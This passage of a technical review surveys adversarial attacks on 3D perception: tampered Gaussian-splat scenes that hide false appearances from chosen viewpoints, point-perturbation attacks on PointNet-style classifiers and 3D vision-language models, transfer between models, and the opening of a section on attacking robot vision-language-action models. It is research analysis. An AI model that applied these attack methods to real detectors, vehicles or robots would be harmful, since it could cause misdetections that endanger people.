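It is less clear how well the defence would work against other attacks. Qiao and colleagues tested it against Poison-Splat and one variant that makes the perturbation harder to notice but isn't designed to get past the filter. They expect it to generalise because attacks mainly use fine detail. However, their black-box attack in AdvSplat searches among smooth patterns, which this filter would largely leave in place. This shows that adversarial perturbations needn't consist of fine detail, although the attack targets a different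 kind of reconstruction and so doesn't refute the defence.

### Putting the attack into the scene

Three further attacks use view-dependent colour on purpose. They differ mainly in what the attacker needs:

| Attack | What the attacker alters | Access to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| CLOAK | photographs from chosen viewpoints, before fitting | none |
| DAGGER | the finished scene file | full (white-box) |
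| ComplicitSplat | the finished scene file | none |

For the CLOAK attack in *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025) rendered a car from 210 directions. The car looked normal in 110 images, had the texture of a road in 80 from above, and showed a stop sign in 20 from behind. The fitted scene kept all three appearances. Images from neighbouring directions were consistent with each other, so the fitting had little to average away, and the spherical harmonics could store the change in appearance from one range of directions to the next.

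YOLOv8, a widely used detector, found the car in 80 of the 110 normal views and missed it in 78 of the 80 views from above. The paper doesn't report how often YOLOv8 finds an ordinary car from above, so it's hard to tell how many of those 78 misses were due to the altered appearance. YOLOv8 missed the unaltered appearance in more than a quarter of the normal views, and overhead views may well be harder.

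DAGGER avoids the fitting. The attacker starts with the finished scene and uses the detector's gradient to change the blobs' colour coefficients directly. In one example, Hull and colleagues got Faster R-CNN, another standard detector, to label a car as a person with more than 70% confidence after 11 steps. They demonstrate the attack on a car and a stop sign but don't give a success rate over many scenes.

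ComplicitSplat also begins with a finished scene, such as one downloaded from a sharing site, but needs neither the original photographs nor the detector. The attacker renders the scene from chosen viewpoints, has an image generator edit those renderings, and fits the scene to them again. The fitting minimises

α · (error in the edited views) + β · (error in the other views)

where the second term compares the other views with their original appearance. Spherical harmonics change smoothly with direction, so an edit tends to spread into neighbouring views. When Hull and colleagues set β to zero, the attack stayed equally strong in the chosen region, but the object's appearance also changed sharply outside it.

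They report that the altered scenes fooled six detectors of several designs, none of which the attacker had used. This black-box success differs from the transfer of a faint perturbation, because a detector can miss a car whose roof looks like asphalt without sharing any fragile feature with a surrogate. A person looking from the same angle might miss the car too. Instead of keeping the change small, the attacker hides it by choosing the viewpoints from which it is visible. GaussTrap, which Hull and colleagues describe as a related attack, also hides false views in splatting scenes, but its evaluation measured only how closely the images matched, not whether a detector failed.

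Filtering fine detail should do little against changes this large and coherent. In a later version of the paper, Hull and colleagues report that ComplicitSplat kept 93.9% of its effectiveness against DefenseSplat. They used their own implementation of the defence, so an independent test would be useful.

ComplicitSplat threatens systems that load a tampered scene and render images from it, for example to simulate driving or plan a drone's route. The tampering changes only the scene file, so a robot looking at the real car would see an ordinary roof. Hull and colleagues do not study printed and rephotographed objects.

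## Why does a pixel perturbation have no direct counterpart in a point cloud?

The classifiers and detectors in the last section received images, even after a 3D reconstruction. A point-cloud classifier takes a list of positions, which has no pixels to change, so a perturbation made for an image can't be applied to a point cloud. Image attack algorithms still work on point clouds if the attacker reruns them from the start, using the point-cloud model's gradients.

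### A grid of colours and a set of positions

In an image, the pixel positions are fixed and only the colours vary. The perturbation δ has one entry for every colour value, so it can be added to the image entry by entry. A point cloud instead lists the positions of its points, often 1,024 of them, as in *Improving the Transferability of 3D Point Cloud Attack* (2024), and shuffling the list doesn't change the object it describes.

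The missing order makes even subtraction unreliable. Take a cloud of two points, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), and a copy that lists them the other way round. Subtracting row by row suggests that both points have moved by 1, although neither has moved at all. Researchers therefore compare clouds by nearest neighbours, for example with the Chamfer distance:

CD(P, P') = mean over p of min over p' of ‖p − p'‖² + mean over p' of min over p of ‖p' − p‖²

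Here p runs over the points of P and p' over those of P'. The distance is zero for the shuffled copy, as it should be.

Adapting an image attack can take little more than new distance measures, which is how the survey by Li and colleagues describes the attack in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, by Chong Xiang and colleagues. Other attacks need more work. One image method starts from a picture of the wrong class and blends it with the original, which is easy because each pixel has a counterpart at the same position in the other image. Averaging the first point of a chair with the first point of a table gives a meaningless position, so the point-cloud version, 3Dhacker, blends the shapes' frequency patterns instead.

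A point cloud also has far fewer numbers to change. A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, about a fiftieth of the number of values in a 224-by-224 colour image, so fewer of the tiny effects that Goodfellow and colleagues described can add up. This does not protect the classifiers much, but it may be one reason why each change has to be larger.

A proportionally similar change is also easier to see in a point cloud than in an image. A brightness shift of 8/255 is about 3% of the available range, and people rarely notice it. Moving points by 3% of the length of a 4.5-metre car shifts them by up to 14 cm, and if neighbouring points move in different directions, a smooth door looks rough. Point coordinates also lack the built-in minimum and maximum of pixel values, so a point can move any distance.

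Repainting an object does not change the output of a classifier that takes only point positions as input. The gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the paint is exactly zero, so allowing larger changes to the paint makes no difference.

Changing pixels can change geometry if a system computes positions from photographs. VGGT is a neural network that does this computation in a single pass, and *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) presents an attack that degrades its point clouds by perturbing the input photographs. A second network generates the perturbations in 50 to 500 milliseconds. The attack stays about equally strong as the number of photographs grows, but only if the second network's training includes a term that aligns the perturbations across views. Without that term the attack is too weak, especially with many photographs,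 much as uncoordinated perturbations were in ordinary reconstruction. The attacker still needs access to the photographs, and the target is still a model that takes pixels as input.

### Critical points

PointNet deals with the missing order by giving every point separately to the same small network h. It then keeps only the largest value of each feature:

F(P) = g(maxᵢ h(pᵢ))

The last part, g, turns these maxima into class scores. The order of the points doesn't matter, because reordering a list doesn't change its largest value.

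Suppose four points give one feature the values 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7. PointNet keeps only the maximum, 0.9. Points that supply the maximum for at least one feature are called critical points. All others have a gradient of zero, which gives a gradient-based attack no direction in which to move them. If the attacker lowers the second point's value to 0.5, the feature falls only to 0.7, because the fourth point then has the maximum. But if any point's value rises to 1.5, the feature also rises to 1.5, and the other points don't limit the increase. A few points far from the object can therefore distort the features severely, and deleting those points largely removes the distortion.

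### Image attacks rerun on points

In *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, Liu, Yu and Su (2019) ran several image attacks on PointNet and its successor PointNet++, and tested defenses against them. They had full access to the models and attacked only objects that the models had classified correctly. On ModelNet40, a standard collection of computer-designed objects in 40 classes, an iterative gradient attack fooled PointNet 90.1% of the time and PointNet++ 96.4% of the time. The next table shows PointNet's error rates on 16 classes they picked because the shapes are easy to tell apart.

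| Attack | No defence | Outliers removed | 100 most influential points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| Iterative gradient | 74.2% | 16.2% | 19.9% |
| Same, with each shift limited to the usual gap between points | 45.2% | 10.9% | 14.2% |
| Same, with points kept on the original surface | 4.3% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| Up to ten points moved a long way | 40.9% | 0.5% | 8.0% |

The attack in the fourth row comes closest to an invisible change. It keeps the object's shape the same and changes only which spots on the surface the points come from. It almost never worked on the 16 distinct classes, though it fooled PointNet 26% of the time on all 40 classes. The ordinary attack evidently succeeds mostly by moving points off the surface, where people and filters can find them.

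The outlier filter computes each point's average distance to its ten nearest neighbours and deletes points for which this distance exceeds the average across all points by more than one standard deviation. It is most effective against the attack in the last row, which moves one point by 0.5 along every axis in each of its ten steps. Each move covers a distance of about 0.87, nearly half the width of the object if it fills a sphere of radius 1. After filtering, the error rate for attacked objects is lower than for clean objects. This may be because the distant points inflate the standard deviation, so the filter deletes fewer genuine points.

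Deleting the 100 most influential points, about a tenth of the cloud, raised the error on clean objects by only 0.7 percentage points. Liu and colleagues attribute this to max-pooling, because when the points with the maximum values are removed, others replace them and still outline the shape. An image classifier has no way to discard a tenth of its pixels with so little loss of accuracy.

Resampling also weakens an attack by discarding points it depends on. If an attack depends on ten particular points and a defence keeps a random half of the cloud, the chance that all ten remain is about 1 in 1,000. A fresh scan has much the same effect, because the scanner measures slightly different spots each time. But an attack doesn't always need every point it moved, and neither resampling nor filtering helps much if the whole surface has changed shape. Mesh Attack deformed a continuous surface, and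 an outlier filter barely weakened it.

Liu and colleagues concluded that point-cloud classifiers are easy to attack but also easier to defend than image classifiers. The claim about attacks has held up well. The claim about defense holds for scattered points and for attackers who ignore the filter, as in their test. They compared their results with other researchers' image results instead of running an image classifier themselves.

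### Language models that take point clouds

Liu and Cheung (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models*, attacked two much larger models, PointLLM and GPT4Point. Each takes 8,192 coloured points, turns them into features with an encoder called Point-BERT, and passes the result to a language model, which describes the object in words. Liu and Cheung had full access to both. Their feature attack moves the points until the features differ from the original ones or, in the targeted version, resemble those of an object from another class. Their caption attack works backwards from the words of the answer. GPT-4 judged whether the answer named the right category. These are the success rates on ModelNet40:

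| Attack | PointLLM | GPT4Point |
|---|---|---|
| Features, any wrong category | 85.4% | 92.9% |
| Features, chosen category | 14.1% | 17.9% |
| Caption, any wrong category | 82.6% | 91.7% |
| Caption, chosen category | 12.1% | 17.1% |
| Caption, chosen category, no limit on the changes to the points | 16.0% | 20.2% |
| Caption, chosen category, encoder output changed directly | 48.9% | 67.6% |

The targeted attacks failed more often than the untargeted ones and distorted the objects more. For PointLLM, the targeted feature attack produced a Chamfer distance 3.6 times that of the untargeted one.

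The procedure in the paper's supplement keeps only objects that the model first named correctly, so the untargeted successes in the first four rows shouldn't include objects the model would have got wrong without an attack. The paper doesn't say whether the last two rows use the same selection, but a mistake on a clean object would rarely match a randomly chosen target. A more useful check would be to measure how often random shifts of the same size change the model's answer, which the paper doesn't report.

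Liu and Cheung attribute the failure of targeted attacks to the encoder's latent space (the space of its features), which they call irregular and non-smooth. Their main evidence is in the last two rows, where changing the encoder's output directly worked three times as often as moving the points, even though neither kind of change was limited.

The direct attack has a large advantage in that comparison that is unrelated to smoothness. It can set the features to any values, including combinations that no point cloud would produce, much as the soft prompts discussed earlier could contain numbers that match no word. An attack on the points can reach only the features of actual point clouds, so it would probably do worse even with a perfectly smooth encoder. The direct attack also missed its target about half the time on PointLLM, and the encoder can't have caused those failures.

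The 16% is also odd because an attacker who can move points anywhere could rearrange a chair's points into the shape of a table, which the model would call a table if it recognises ordinary tables. Successful attacks must therefore exist for many of these objects, but the search didn't find them. This could be because the features change erratically as the points move, or because the search used too few steps or a poorly chosen step size.

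The difficulty doesn't seem to come from point clouds themselves either. In 2019, Liu and colleagues got PointNet to give the chosen label in 79.6% of targeted attacks, using a larger budget than in their untargeted tests. Miao and colleagues later reached 98% with isometric shapes. The encoder, the language model or the optimiser must make the difference here, but the experiments don't separate their effects.

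The paper also claims that its two models resist targeted attacks better than 2D vision-language models do. Its evidence for the 2D models comes from published work by Yunqing Zhao and colleagues, which used different models, different goals and a pixel budget that has no equivalent in shifted points. Repeating the attacks in the last two rows of the table on an image model, with pixels in place of points, would have been a fairer test. If changing the encoder's output also worked three times as often there, we could learn little about 3D from the gap.

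A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests a simpler obstacle, which is that keeping the shape plausible weakens the attack. Liu and Cheung normally kept shapes plausible by making neighbouring points move together. With this smoothing, the targeted caption attack succeeded on 8.2% of objects with PointLLM and 10.3% with GPT4Point. Without it, but still with limits on where and how far points moved, the rates were 15.6% and 18.1%, close to those with no limits at all. Smoothing therefore reduced the success rate more than the limits did. Pixel attacks usually don't need smoothing, because people overlook faint noise in a photograph.

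The smoothing probably also explains why the old defences had so little effect. Removing outliers reduced the success rate of the untargeted feature attack only from 85.4% to 84.9% on PointLLM and from 92.9% to 91.8% on GPT4Point, and randomly dropping points reduced it to 82.8% and 89.4%, respectively. When neighbouring points move together, few become outliers, and the points left after random dropping still form the altered shape.

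### Why images transfer to videos

Attacks do carry over between some kinds of data. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, attacked models that recognise human actions in video clips, using only ordinary image classifiers as surrogates. They took each frame separately and altered it, by at most 16/255, until the features in a middle layer of the image classifier had as little as possible in common with the original ones:

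minimise over δ: cos(φ(x + δ), φ(x)), with no colour value changing by more than 16/255

where φ gives the middle-layer features. They then put the frames back in order and gave the clip to six video models that they hadn't used in the attack. With four image classifiers combined, an average of 77.88% of clips from one collection and 65.68% from another received a wrong label.

A video clip is a stack of images, so every entry of δ corresponds to a pixel in a frame. The early layers of image and video networks also respond to similar patterns. Wei and colleagues found that as the attack changed an image classifier's features, a video model's features changed with them, with correlations close to 1. They had trained the video models from scratch, so the similarity wasn't inherited from the image classifiers' weights. The best single surrogate was a ResNet-101, whose design is closest to that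 of the video models.

The video models are "3D" networks, but their third dimension is time. The result shows that an attack can transfer to another kind of data if the pixels line up and the low-level features are alike, and a point cloud meets neither condition. Even for video, attacks made on the image surrogates did worse than attacks made on one of the video models on the collection with richer motion, probably because single frames contain no motion for an image classifier to learn from.

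### 3D models with an image network inside

Some 3D recognisers render or project a shape into several images and classify those with an image network, so an image attack should be most likely to work on them.

*Adversarial Attacks for Multi-view Deep Models* (Sun and Sun, 2020) comes closest to a direct test. Its target was MVCNN, which takes twelve renderings of an object, one every 30 degrees, computes features for each, and keeps the largest value of each feature across the views, as PointNet does across points. Sun and Sun trained a separate image classifier for each view, attacked those classifiers, and gave the altered renderings to MVCNN. The attacks lowered the image classifiers' accuracy by 58 to 67 percentage points. MVCNN's accuracy, originally 94.5%, fell by at most 0.41 points when one view was altered and by 28 to 31 points when all twelve were.

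Pixel perturbations can therefore transfer to a 3D recogniser, at about half strength, if the attacker alters every view. But the conditions were very favourable to the attack. The image classifiers and MVCNN started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same renderings. The attacker also edited the renderings directly, but in a real system these exist only inside the software, after it has measured the object. The experiment doesn't show whether any change to the object alone would produce those pixels, or which change would.

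In *A Deeper Look at 3D Shape Classifiers*, Su, Gadelha and colleagues (2018) attacked the shape instead, computing gradients through the rendering step. Each shape was a 30 by 30 by 30 grid of cells with occupancies between 0 (empty) and 1 (full), and the software rendered it as six pictures for an image network. When the network had first been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the attack succeeded in 399 of 400 cases and needed an average change of 0.006 per cell. Without that training, it succeeded in 290 cases, with an average change of 0.041. The second average presumably excludes the 110 failed attacks, so the real difference is probably larger.

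This suggests that a 3D recogniser can inherit the weaknesses of image networks along with their strengths, although Su and colleagues computed the perturbations on the target rather than transferring them from photographs. A grid of cells is also much more like an image than a point cloud is, because every cell has a fixed position. An occupancy of 0.994 has no physical meaning, and rounding each cell to empty or full would remove the perturbation.

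PointCLIP applies the same idea to CLIP, the model that matches images with text. According to *CLIP-based Point Cloud Classification via Point Cloud to Image Translation* (2024), it projects the points into depth maps, in which brightness stands for distance, and gives these to CLIP's image encoder. Perturbations that fool CLIP on photographs are well known, but the projection makes them harder to use against PointCLIP because the attacker can change the depth map only by moving points.

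The projections tested by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust 3D Point Clouds Classification based on Declarative Defenders*, show how restrictive this is. The simplest one drops one coordinate and rounds the other two to a grid of 456 by 456 pixels. A cloud of 1,024 points then fills at most 0.5% of the picture. Moving a point within its pixel changes nothing, and moving it further switches one pixel off and another on, so a faint change across the whole picture is impossible. Another projection computes brightness from a point's distance d to the image plane:

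I = exp(−(d − α)/β)

where α and β are constants. This does allow small changes in brightness, but every point sets a block of 3 by 3 pixels to the same value, and pixels without a point stay black. PointCLIP V2, as *DMP-3DAD* (2026) describes it, sorts the points into cells first, then fills gaps and smooths the result, which would probably blur small shifts even more.

These pictures also differ greatly from photographs in how CLIP represents them. With no further training, CLIP correctly classified only 5% of objects from the simple projection, compared with 2.5% for random guessing among 40 classes. Accuracy rose to 27% when a network first turned the points into a realistic rendering. A perturbation that exploits CLIP's features for photographs may have little effect in such pictures, even if an attacker could find points that produce it.

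There seems to be no published experiment that transfers a perturbation from a photograph to PointCLIP or to a point-cloud network, so the claim that such transfer fails rests mostly on inference. The inference is strong for classifiers that take only coordinates, since changing an object's colour can't change their input. It is much weaker for models that also take a colour for each point, such as PointLLM and GPT4Point. Liu and Cheung measured only geometric distortion and report no attack on the colours alone. The inference is also weaker for 3D encoders trained to reproduce CLIP's features. *Learning Robust 3D Representation from CLIP via Dual Denoising* (2024) attacks encoders of this kind, but by moving points and using the 3D model's own gradients. Attacking them with CLIP's image encoder as the surrogate remains untested.

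## Why do point-cloud attacks rarely carry over to other point-cloud models?

Point-cloud classifiers all take a list of coordinates, so a cloud altered to fool one can be fed to another without conversion, but it usually has little effect on the second. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 3D-Adv, the early point-shifting method from *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, on four classifiers and two collections of computer-designed objects. Among objects that the classifiers got right without an attack, 3D-Adv fooled the attacked model on at least 99.6% and the other three on 0.07% to 3.1%, mostly between 1% and 2%.

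The perturbation budget was large. No coordinate could change by more than 0.18, which is 9% of the object's width if the cloud fills a sphere of radius 1, and a second test allowed 0.45. With the larger budget, 3D-Adv examples made on DGCNN fooled PointNet 1.5% of the time, up from 1.4%. 3D-Adv searches for a small change that fools the surrogate, so it probably stops just past the surrogate's decision boundary even when the budget allows a larger change. Tramèr and colleagues had found that image attacks of this kind also transfer poorly. In the same test, the larger budget raised the success rate of MAT-Adv, which Tang and colleagues designed for transfer, from 24.1% to 75.2%, so poor transfer isn't inevitable.

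### Why the tables disagree

Other papers give 3D-Adv noticeably higher rates. Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues (2026), in *TOPO-ADV*, present an attack that alters an object's loops and cavities. For transfer from DGCNN to PointNet on ModelNet40, they list 9.2% for 3D-Adv, 19.6% for an attack called AdvPC, 21.3% for another called PF-Attack and 21.2% for their own. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance*, who call their attack CFG, also list 9.2% for 3D-Adv. But Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective*, whose attack is called CoSA, give 3.6% for the same models, object collection and nominal budget. (Keke Tang is the first author of both this paper and the one on MAT-Adv.) These are 3D-Adv's success rates in the different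 papers, all with a limit of 0.18:

| Paper | Objects | DGCNN to PointNet | PointNet to DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAT-Adv | ModelNet10 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| MAT-Adv | ShapeNet Part | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| CoSA | ModelNet40 | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| CFG and Topo-ADV | ModelNet40 | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| CoSA | ScanObjectNN (real scans) | 4.3% | 9.0% |

The higher ModelNet40 figures in both papers come from the paper that introduced PF-Attack. Pang and colleagues ran their own tests on 250 clouds from ten categories, so each cloud accounts for 0.4 percentage points. All the figures they reprint for 3D-Adv and AdvPC are multiples of 0.4, but several of those for PF-Attack and CFG aren't, which suggests that they were calculated over a different number of clouds or averaged over several runs. If the older figures count all 250 clouds, they include objects that the target would have misclassified without an attack,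 which could explain part of the gap between 9.2% and 3.6%.

The limits on how far points can move also differ. Nampoothiry and colleagues let Topo-ADV move each point a distance of at most 0.18. The MAT-Adv and CoSA tests apply the 0.18 limit to each coordinate, so a point can move diagonally by up to 0.18 · √3, or about 0.31. If the attacks that Topo-ADV roughly matched used the usual limit per coordinate, they could move points farther than Topo-ADV could.

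In the CoSA paper, Tang and colleagues report a 90.4% success rate for CFG on PointNet, the model it attacked, while CFG's designers reported 100%. Both groups report the same 39.3% for its transfer to DGCNN, so Tang and colleagues may have combined a new measurement with an old one. Differences of a few percentage points between papers therefore mean very little. These tables also can't show whether point-cloud attacks transfer worse than image attacks, because the budgets aren't comparable.

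### Overfitting, grouping and critical points

The usual explanation for poor transfer is that attacks overfit to the surrogate. An attack that only has to raise the surrogate's classification error will damage any feature that helps the surrogate classify, including features no other model uses. Pang and colleagues tested this by aiming their attack at different layers of DGCNN and found that attacks on the second layer transferred best. They argue that the first layer hasn't learned the features that matter for classification, while the third and fourth are too specific to the surrogate.

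MAT-Adv provides a second piece of evidence. At each step of the optimisation, it switches off the perturbation on a random half of the object so that the attack doesn't depend on any single combination of changes. When Tang and colleagues removed this random switching, transfer from PointNet to PointConv, a classifier that applies convolutions to points, fell from 40.8% to 20.9%.

Point-cloud models also differ in how they group points. PointNet processes each point separately until it takes a maximum over all points at the end. DGCNN links each point to its nearest neighbours and uses the offsets between them, while PointNet++ summarises small regions and then combines them into larger ones. If two neighbouring points are 0.05 apart and an attacker moves one of them 0.02 further away, PointNet receives one coordinate that has changed by 1% of the object's width, but the offset that DGCNN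 uses grows by 40%. If both points move by 0.02 in the same direction, the offset doesn't change, although DGCNN can still respond because it also uses the positions themselves. An attack optimised against DGCNN may well rely on changes that hardly affect PointNet.

Pang and colleagues' results partly fit the explanation that models group points differently. Clouds altered to fool one version of PointNet++ fooled the other version 84.7% of the time but PointNet only 18.1% of the time. Clouds made on DGCNN, which also uses neighbourhoods, fooled the first version of PointNet++ 88.9% of the time and PointNet 29.3%. But clouds made on PointNet fooled the first version of PointNet++ 80.6% of the time. The difference in how two models group points is the same in both directions, so it can't explain an asymmetry this large.

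Attacks probably fail to transfer partly because of the target models. Tang and colleagues used four attacks to make adversarial examples on DGCNN, then tested them on newer classifiers. With a perturbation limit of 0.18, all four attacks succeeded at least a third of the time on Mamba3D, but none exceeded 22% on CurveNet or on two transformer-based models. With a limit of 0.45, the success rates were at least 48% on Mamba3D and at most about 34% on the other three. The formula of Demontis and colleagues would explain this difference if Mamba3D has steeper gradients than the other models.

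The CFG paper offers some evidence against a third suggestion, that each model depends on different critical points, so moving those that matter to one leaves the others unaffected. Pang and colleagues scored the importance of every point to several models and coloured the top 200 of 1,024. The coloured points fell in similar places, such as the nose, wings and tail of an aeroplane. This suggests that the models rely on much the same parts, though the comparison is only visual. A count of shared points would be more convincing, if compared with the 39 or so that two random selections would share. The models may still measure different things in those parts, which would again point to grouping and overfitting as the explanation.

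### Making an attack less specific to its surrogate

The remedies all restrict the attack in some way, so that it can't exploit every peculiarity of the surrogate.

AdvPC uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a cloud into a short code and then rebuilds the cloud from it. The altered cloud P' must fool the surrogate f both before and after it passes through the autoencoder A, so the attack minimises something like

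L(f(P')) + L(f(A(P')))

where L falls as the attack improves. Rebuilding tends to remove irregular detail, so the attack has to rely on changes that remain afterwards. In the figures that the CFG paper reprints, this raised transfer from PointNet to DGCNN on ModelNet40 to 22.4%, compared with 6.8% for 3D-Adv.

CFG goes after the features that matter most to the classification, on the assumption that other models use them too. It adds a term to the attack's loss,

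Σ G · A(P')

where A(P') now stands for the surrogate's features in a middle layer and G for the gradients that measure their importance. Minimising the sum suppresses important features most. With the classification loss alone, Pang and colleagues fooled DGCNN 0.2% of the time with clouds made on PointNet. With the extra term they reached 37.5%. (The 0.2% would be half a cloud out of 250, so it must be an average or come from another sample.) The size of the improvement is hard to dismiss, even if the exact starting point is uncertain.

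CoSA restricts the cloud more severely. Its autoencoder gives each cloud a code z of 384 numbers. For each class, the attacker groups the codes of known objects and keeps five typical ones, the prototypes, as the columns of a matrix D. The cloud then becomes a weighted mixture of prototypes, z ≈ Dα, and the attack changes the prototypes while the weights α stay fixed:

z' = (D + UΓ)α

Here U contains three directions in the space of codes, and Γ sets how far each prototype moves along them. Tang and colleagues tested transfer from PointNet to DGCNN on ModelNet40, and it rose from 27.4% without these restrictions to 55.1% with both.

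They present the small number of directions as one of the two reasons for this, but the algebra doesn't support giving it much weight. The attacker optimises U as well as Γ, so for a single cloud even one direction is enough to turn z into any other code. Penalties in the loss may steer the search, but limiting it to three directions doesn't exclude any code. In the measurements, the prototypes alone reached 52.3%, so most of the gain comes from redrawing the object as a mixture of typical members of its class. We can't tell how much of that gain is due to the attack without knowing how often DGCNN misclassifies the redrawn object before it is perturbed.

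Tang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack*, argue that strict limits on individual points are themselves an obstacle to transfer. They surround the object with a coarse mesh, the cage, and write each point as a weighted average of the cage's corners:

pᵢ = Σⱼ λᵢⱼ cⱼ

The attack moves only the corners cⱼ. Neighbouring points have similar weights, so they move together and the surface stays smooth. When used against PointNet, this attack changed the curvature of ModelNet40 objects about a quarter as much as 3D-Adv did, by one measure.

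MAT-Adv alters an object's medial axis transform, which describes a solid by the largest spheres that fit inside it. It uses 128 spheres, with eight surface points for each. The attacker changes the spheres' centres and radii, along with some learned features attached to them, and a decoder turns the result back into a point cloud. Classifiers correctly labelled about 97 to 99% of clean clouds rebuilt this way, so the rebuilding itself can't explain the attack's success. Tang and colleagues found that the attack transferred well only when they changed the learned features as well as the spheres.

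### Boundaries found without a classifier

Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *NoPain*, avoid overfitting to a surrogate by not using one. They encode all the clouds with an autoencoder and compute an optimal transport map, which assigns random noise to the codes at the lowest total cost. Each code receives its own region of the noise. Where two neighbouring regions lead to very different codes, the map jumps, and the researchers treat the jump as a natural boundary in the data. They then mix the two codes,

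ŷ = λ · y₁ + (1 − λ) · y₂

and decode the mixture into a new cloud. On ModelNet40, they count two codes as very different if the angle between them exceeds 1.6, presumably in radians, or about 92 degrees. (The printed formula gives the cosine of the angle, which can never exceed 1.)

The better version of NoPain fooled four ModelNet40 classifiers 82.8% to 100% of the time, compared with 13% to 30% for AdvPC clouds made on PointNet++. It also took 0.026 seconds per cloud, compared with 6.2 for AdvPC. SI-Adv, another attack in the same comparison, succeeded 54.5% to 91.3% of the time, so an attack that uses a classifier can still reach a high rate. On ShapeNet Part, though, SI-Adv's rate fell below 27% on three of the four targets, while NoPain's stayed above 53%.

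The main doubt about NoPain is whether the altered objects still belong to their original categories. Li and colleagues write that sampling in these regions produces objects of mixed categories. If a cloud is partly a chair and partly a table, labeling it "table" isn't clearly a mistake. The average Chamfer distances from the original objects were small, and similar to those of some ordinary attacks, so most objects probably kept their general shape. But some changes of category depend on small details, and the average can be small even if some objects changed shape. Asking people to name the altered objects would be the most direct test.

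### Is it the shape that transfers?

The same question applies, though less strongly, to every attack that deforms the whole object. If an attack makes a chair more like a stool, another model may give a different answer because the object itself has changed.

Several results fit this explanation. When Tang and colleagues gave CoSA a stronger penalty on visible distortion, success on the attacked model hardly changed, but transfer fell steadily. They also report that attacks with better transfer generally distort objects more, and 3D-Adv distorts them least. MAT-Adv's changes also survive attempts to repair the shape better than AdvPC's do. In white-box tests on PointNet with a limit of 0.45, IF-Defense reduced AdvPC's success rate from 100% to 1.2%, while MAT-Adv still succeeded 42% of the time.

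The direction of a perturbation must matter as well as its size. In the CoSA paper, CoSA transferred better than CFG and PF-Attack with smaller distortions on all three measures. In the MAT-Adv study, AdvPC's transfer rate between PointNet and DGCNN on ModelNet10 was 5.2% at both the smaller and larger perturbation limits. On real scans, the larger limit raised MAT-Adv's rate for the same pair of models only from 44.9% to 47.0%. Smoothness probably helps because many kinds of model respond to a coherent change in a chair leg, while scattered shifts mainly affect models that happen to be sensitive to them.

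The results with defences also suggest that the altered shapes are less robust than the word "undefendable" in the MAT-Adv title implies. With a limit of 0.45, Tang and colleagues found that adversarial clouds made on PointNet fooled the three other classifiers 41% to 54% of the time. When those classifiers used IF-Defense, the rates dropped to between 10.6% and 12.5%. If most of the transfer came from objects that had truly become something else, a defence based only on what plausible surfaces look like shouldn't have undone so much of it.

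A better test would deform each object at random, with the same size and smoothness as the attack. If random deformations fooled other models nearly as often as the attack did, the attack's transfer would mostly reflect the models' general weakness on unusual shapes. If they rarely did, the optimisation must have found directions to which several models are vulnerable. MAT-Adv's test on rebuilt clean clouds checks the effect of the decoder but not the effect of random deformation.

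### From single objects to scenes

All of these tests give the classifier one object at a time. ScanObjectNN comes closest to a real scene because its objects come from scans of real rooms, with noise, missing parts and some background. Transfer rates are usually higher on this dataset. For example, AdvPC clouds made on PointNet fooled DGCNN 26.3% of the time on ScanObjectNN, compared with 11.9% on ShapeNet Part. Tang and colleagues and Pang and colleagues warn against taking the higher rates as evidence of a stronger attack. The classifiers are less reliable on such data, so even a weak perturbation can push an object across a decision boundary.

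A full scene adds difficulties for the attacker that are only partly present in ScanObjectNN. A lidar records only the side of a car that faces it, and the number of points on the car falls roughly with the square of the distance. A car that returns 1,000 points at 10 metres returns about 40 at 50 metres, too few to carry a pattern designed for 1,024 points. The model's task is also different, because a detector has to find the object first and a segmentation model labels every point separately. Pang and colleagues expect segmentation to need a modified attack, because these models rely on local structure and the altered points would have to stay consistent with their neighbours.

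An attacker can avoid the transfer problem by querying the target directly, which removes the need for a surrogate that resembles it. In a hard-label attack, the attacker sees only the model's final answer to each trial input and uses it to choose the next one. 3DHacker does this for single objects, and researchers presented a hard-label attack on whole scenes at the CVPR 2025 conference. These attacks require the target to answer many trial inputs, which the owner of a robot or vehicle has little reason to allow.

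## How well do attacks carry over to robots whose model the attacker cannot inspect?

An attacker who can't query a robot needs a surrogate. The surrogate may be closely related to the target, because several leading robot models are public and a company can build its own by training one of them further. In simulation, attacks made on a public model transfer very well to models trained from it. Between less closely related models, the reported effect ranges from almost none to making the robot fail in most trials, and there is little evidence from real robots.

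### From a camera frame to a movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera pictures and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", and returns a movement. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps for OpenVLA, a widely used public model. As in a vision-language model (VLM), image encoders and a projector prepare the picture for a language model, which combines it with the instruction. An action head turns the result into a command, typically seven numbers for the hand's change in position, its rotation and the gripper. The arm moves slightly, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats.

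Models differ most in the last step, when they produce the robot's movements. OpenVLA picks each number in a movement from a fixed list, much as a language model picks its next word, while π0, another public model, generates several continuous movements at once. Wang, Xu and Li note in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) that some attacks made for OpenVLA's lists can't be run on π0.

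An image classifier's answer has no influence on the next image, but a robot's movement does. With R for rendering and θ for the camera as before, c for the instruction and P for the physics of the scene, the loop is

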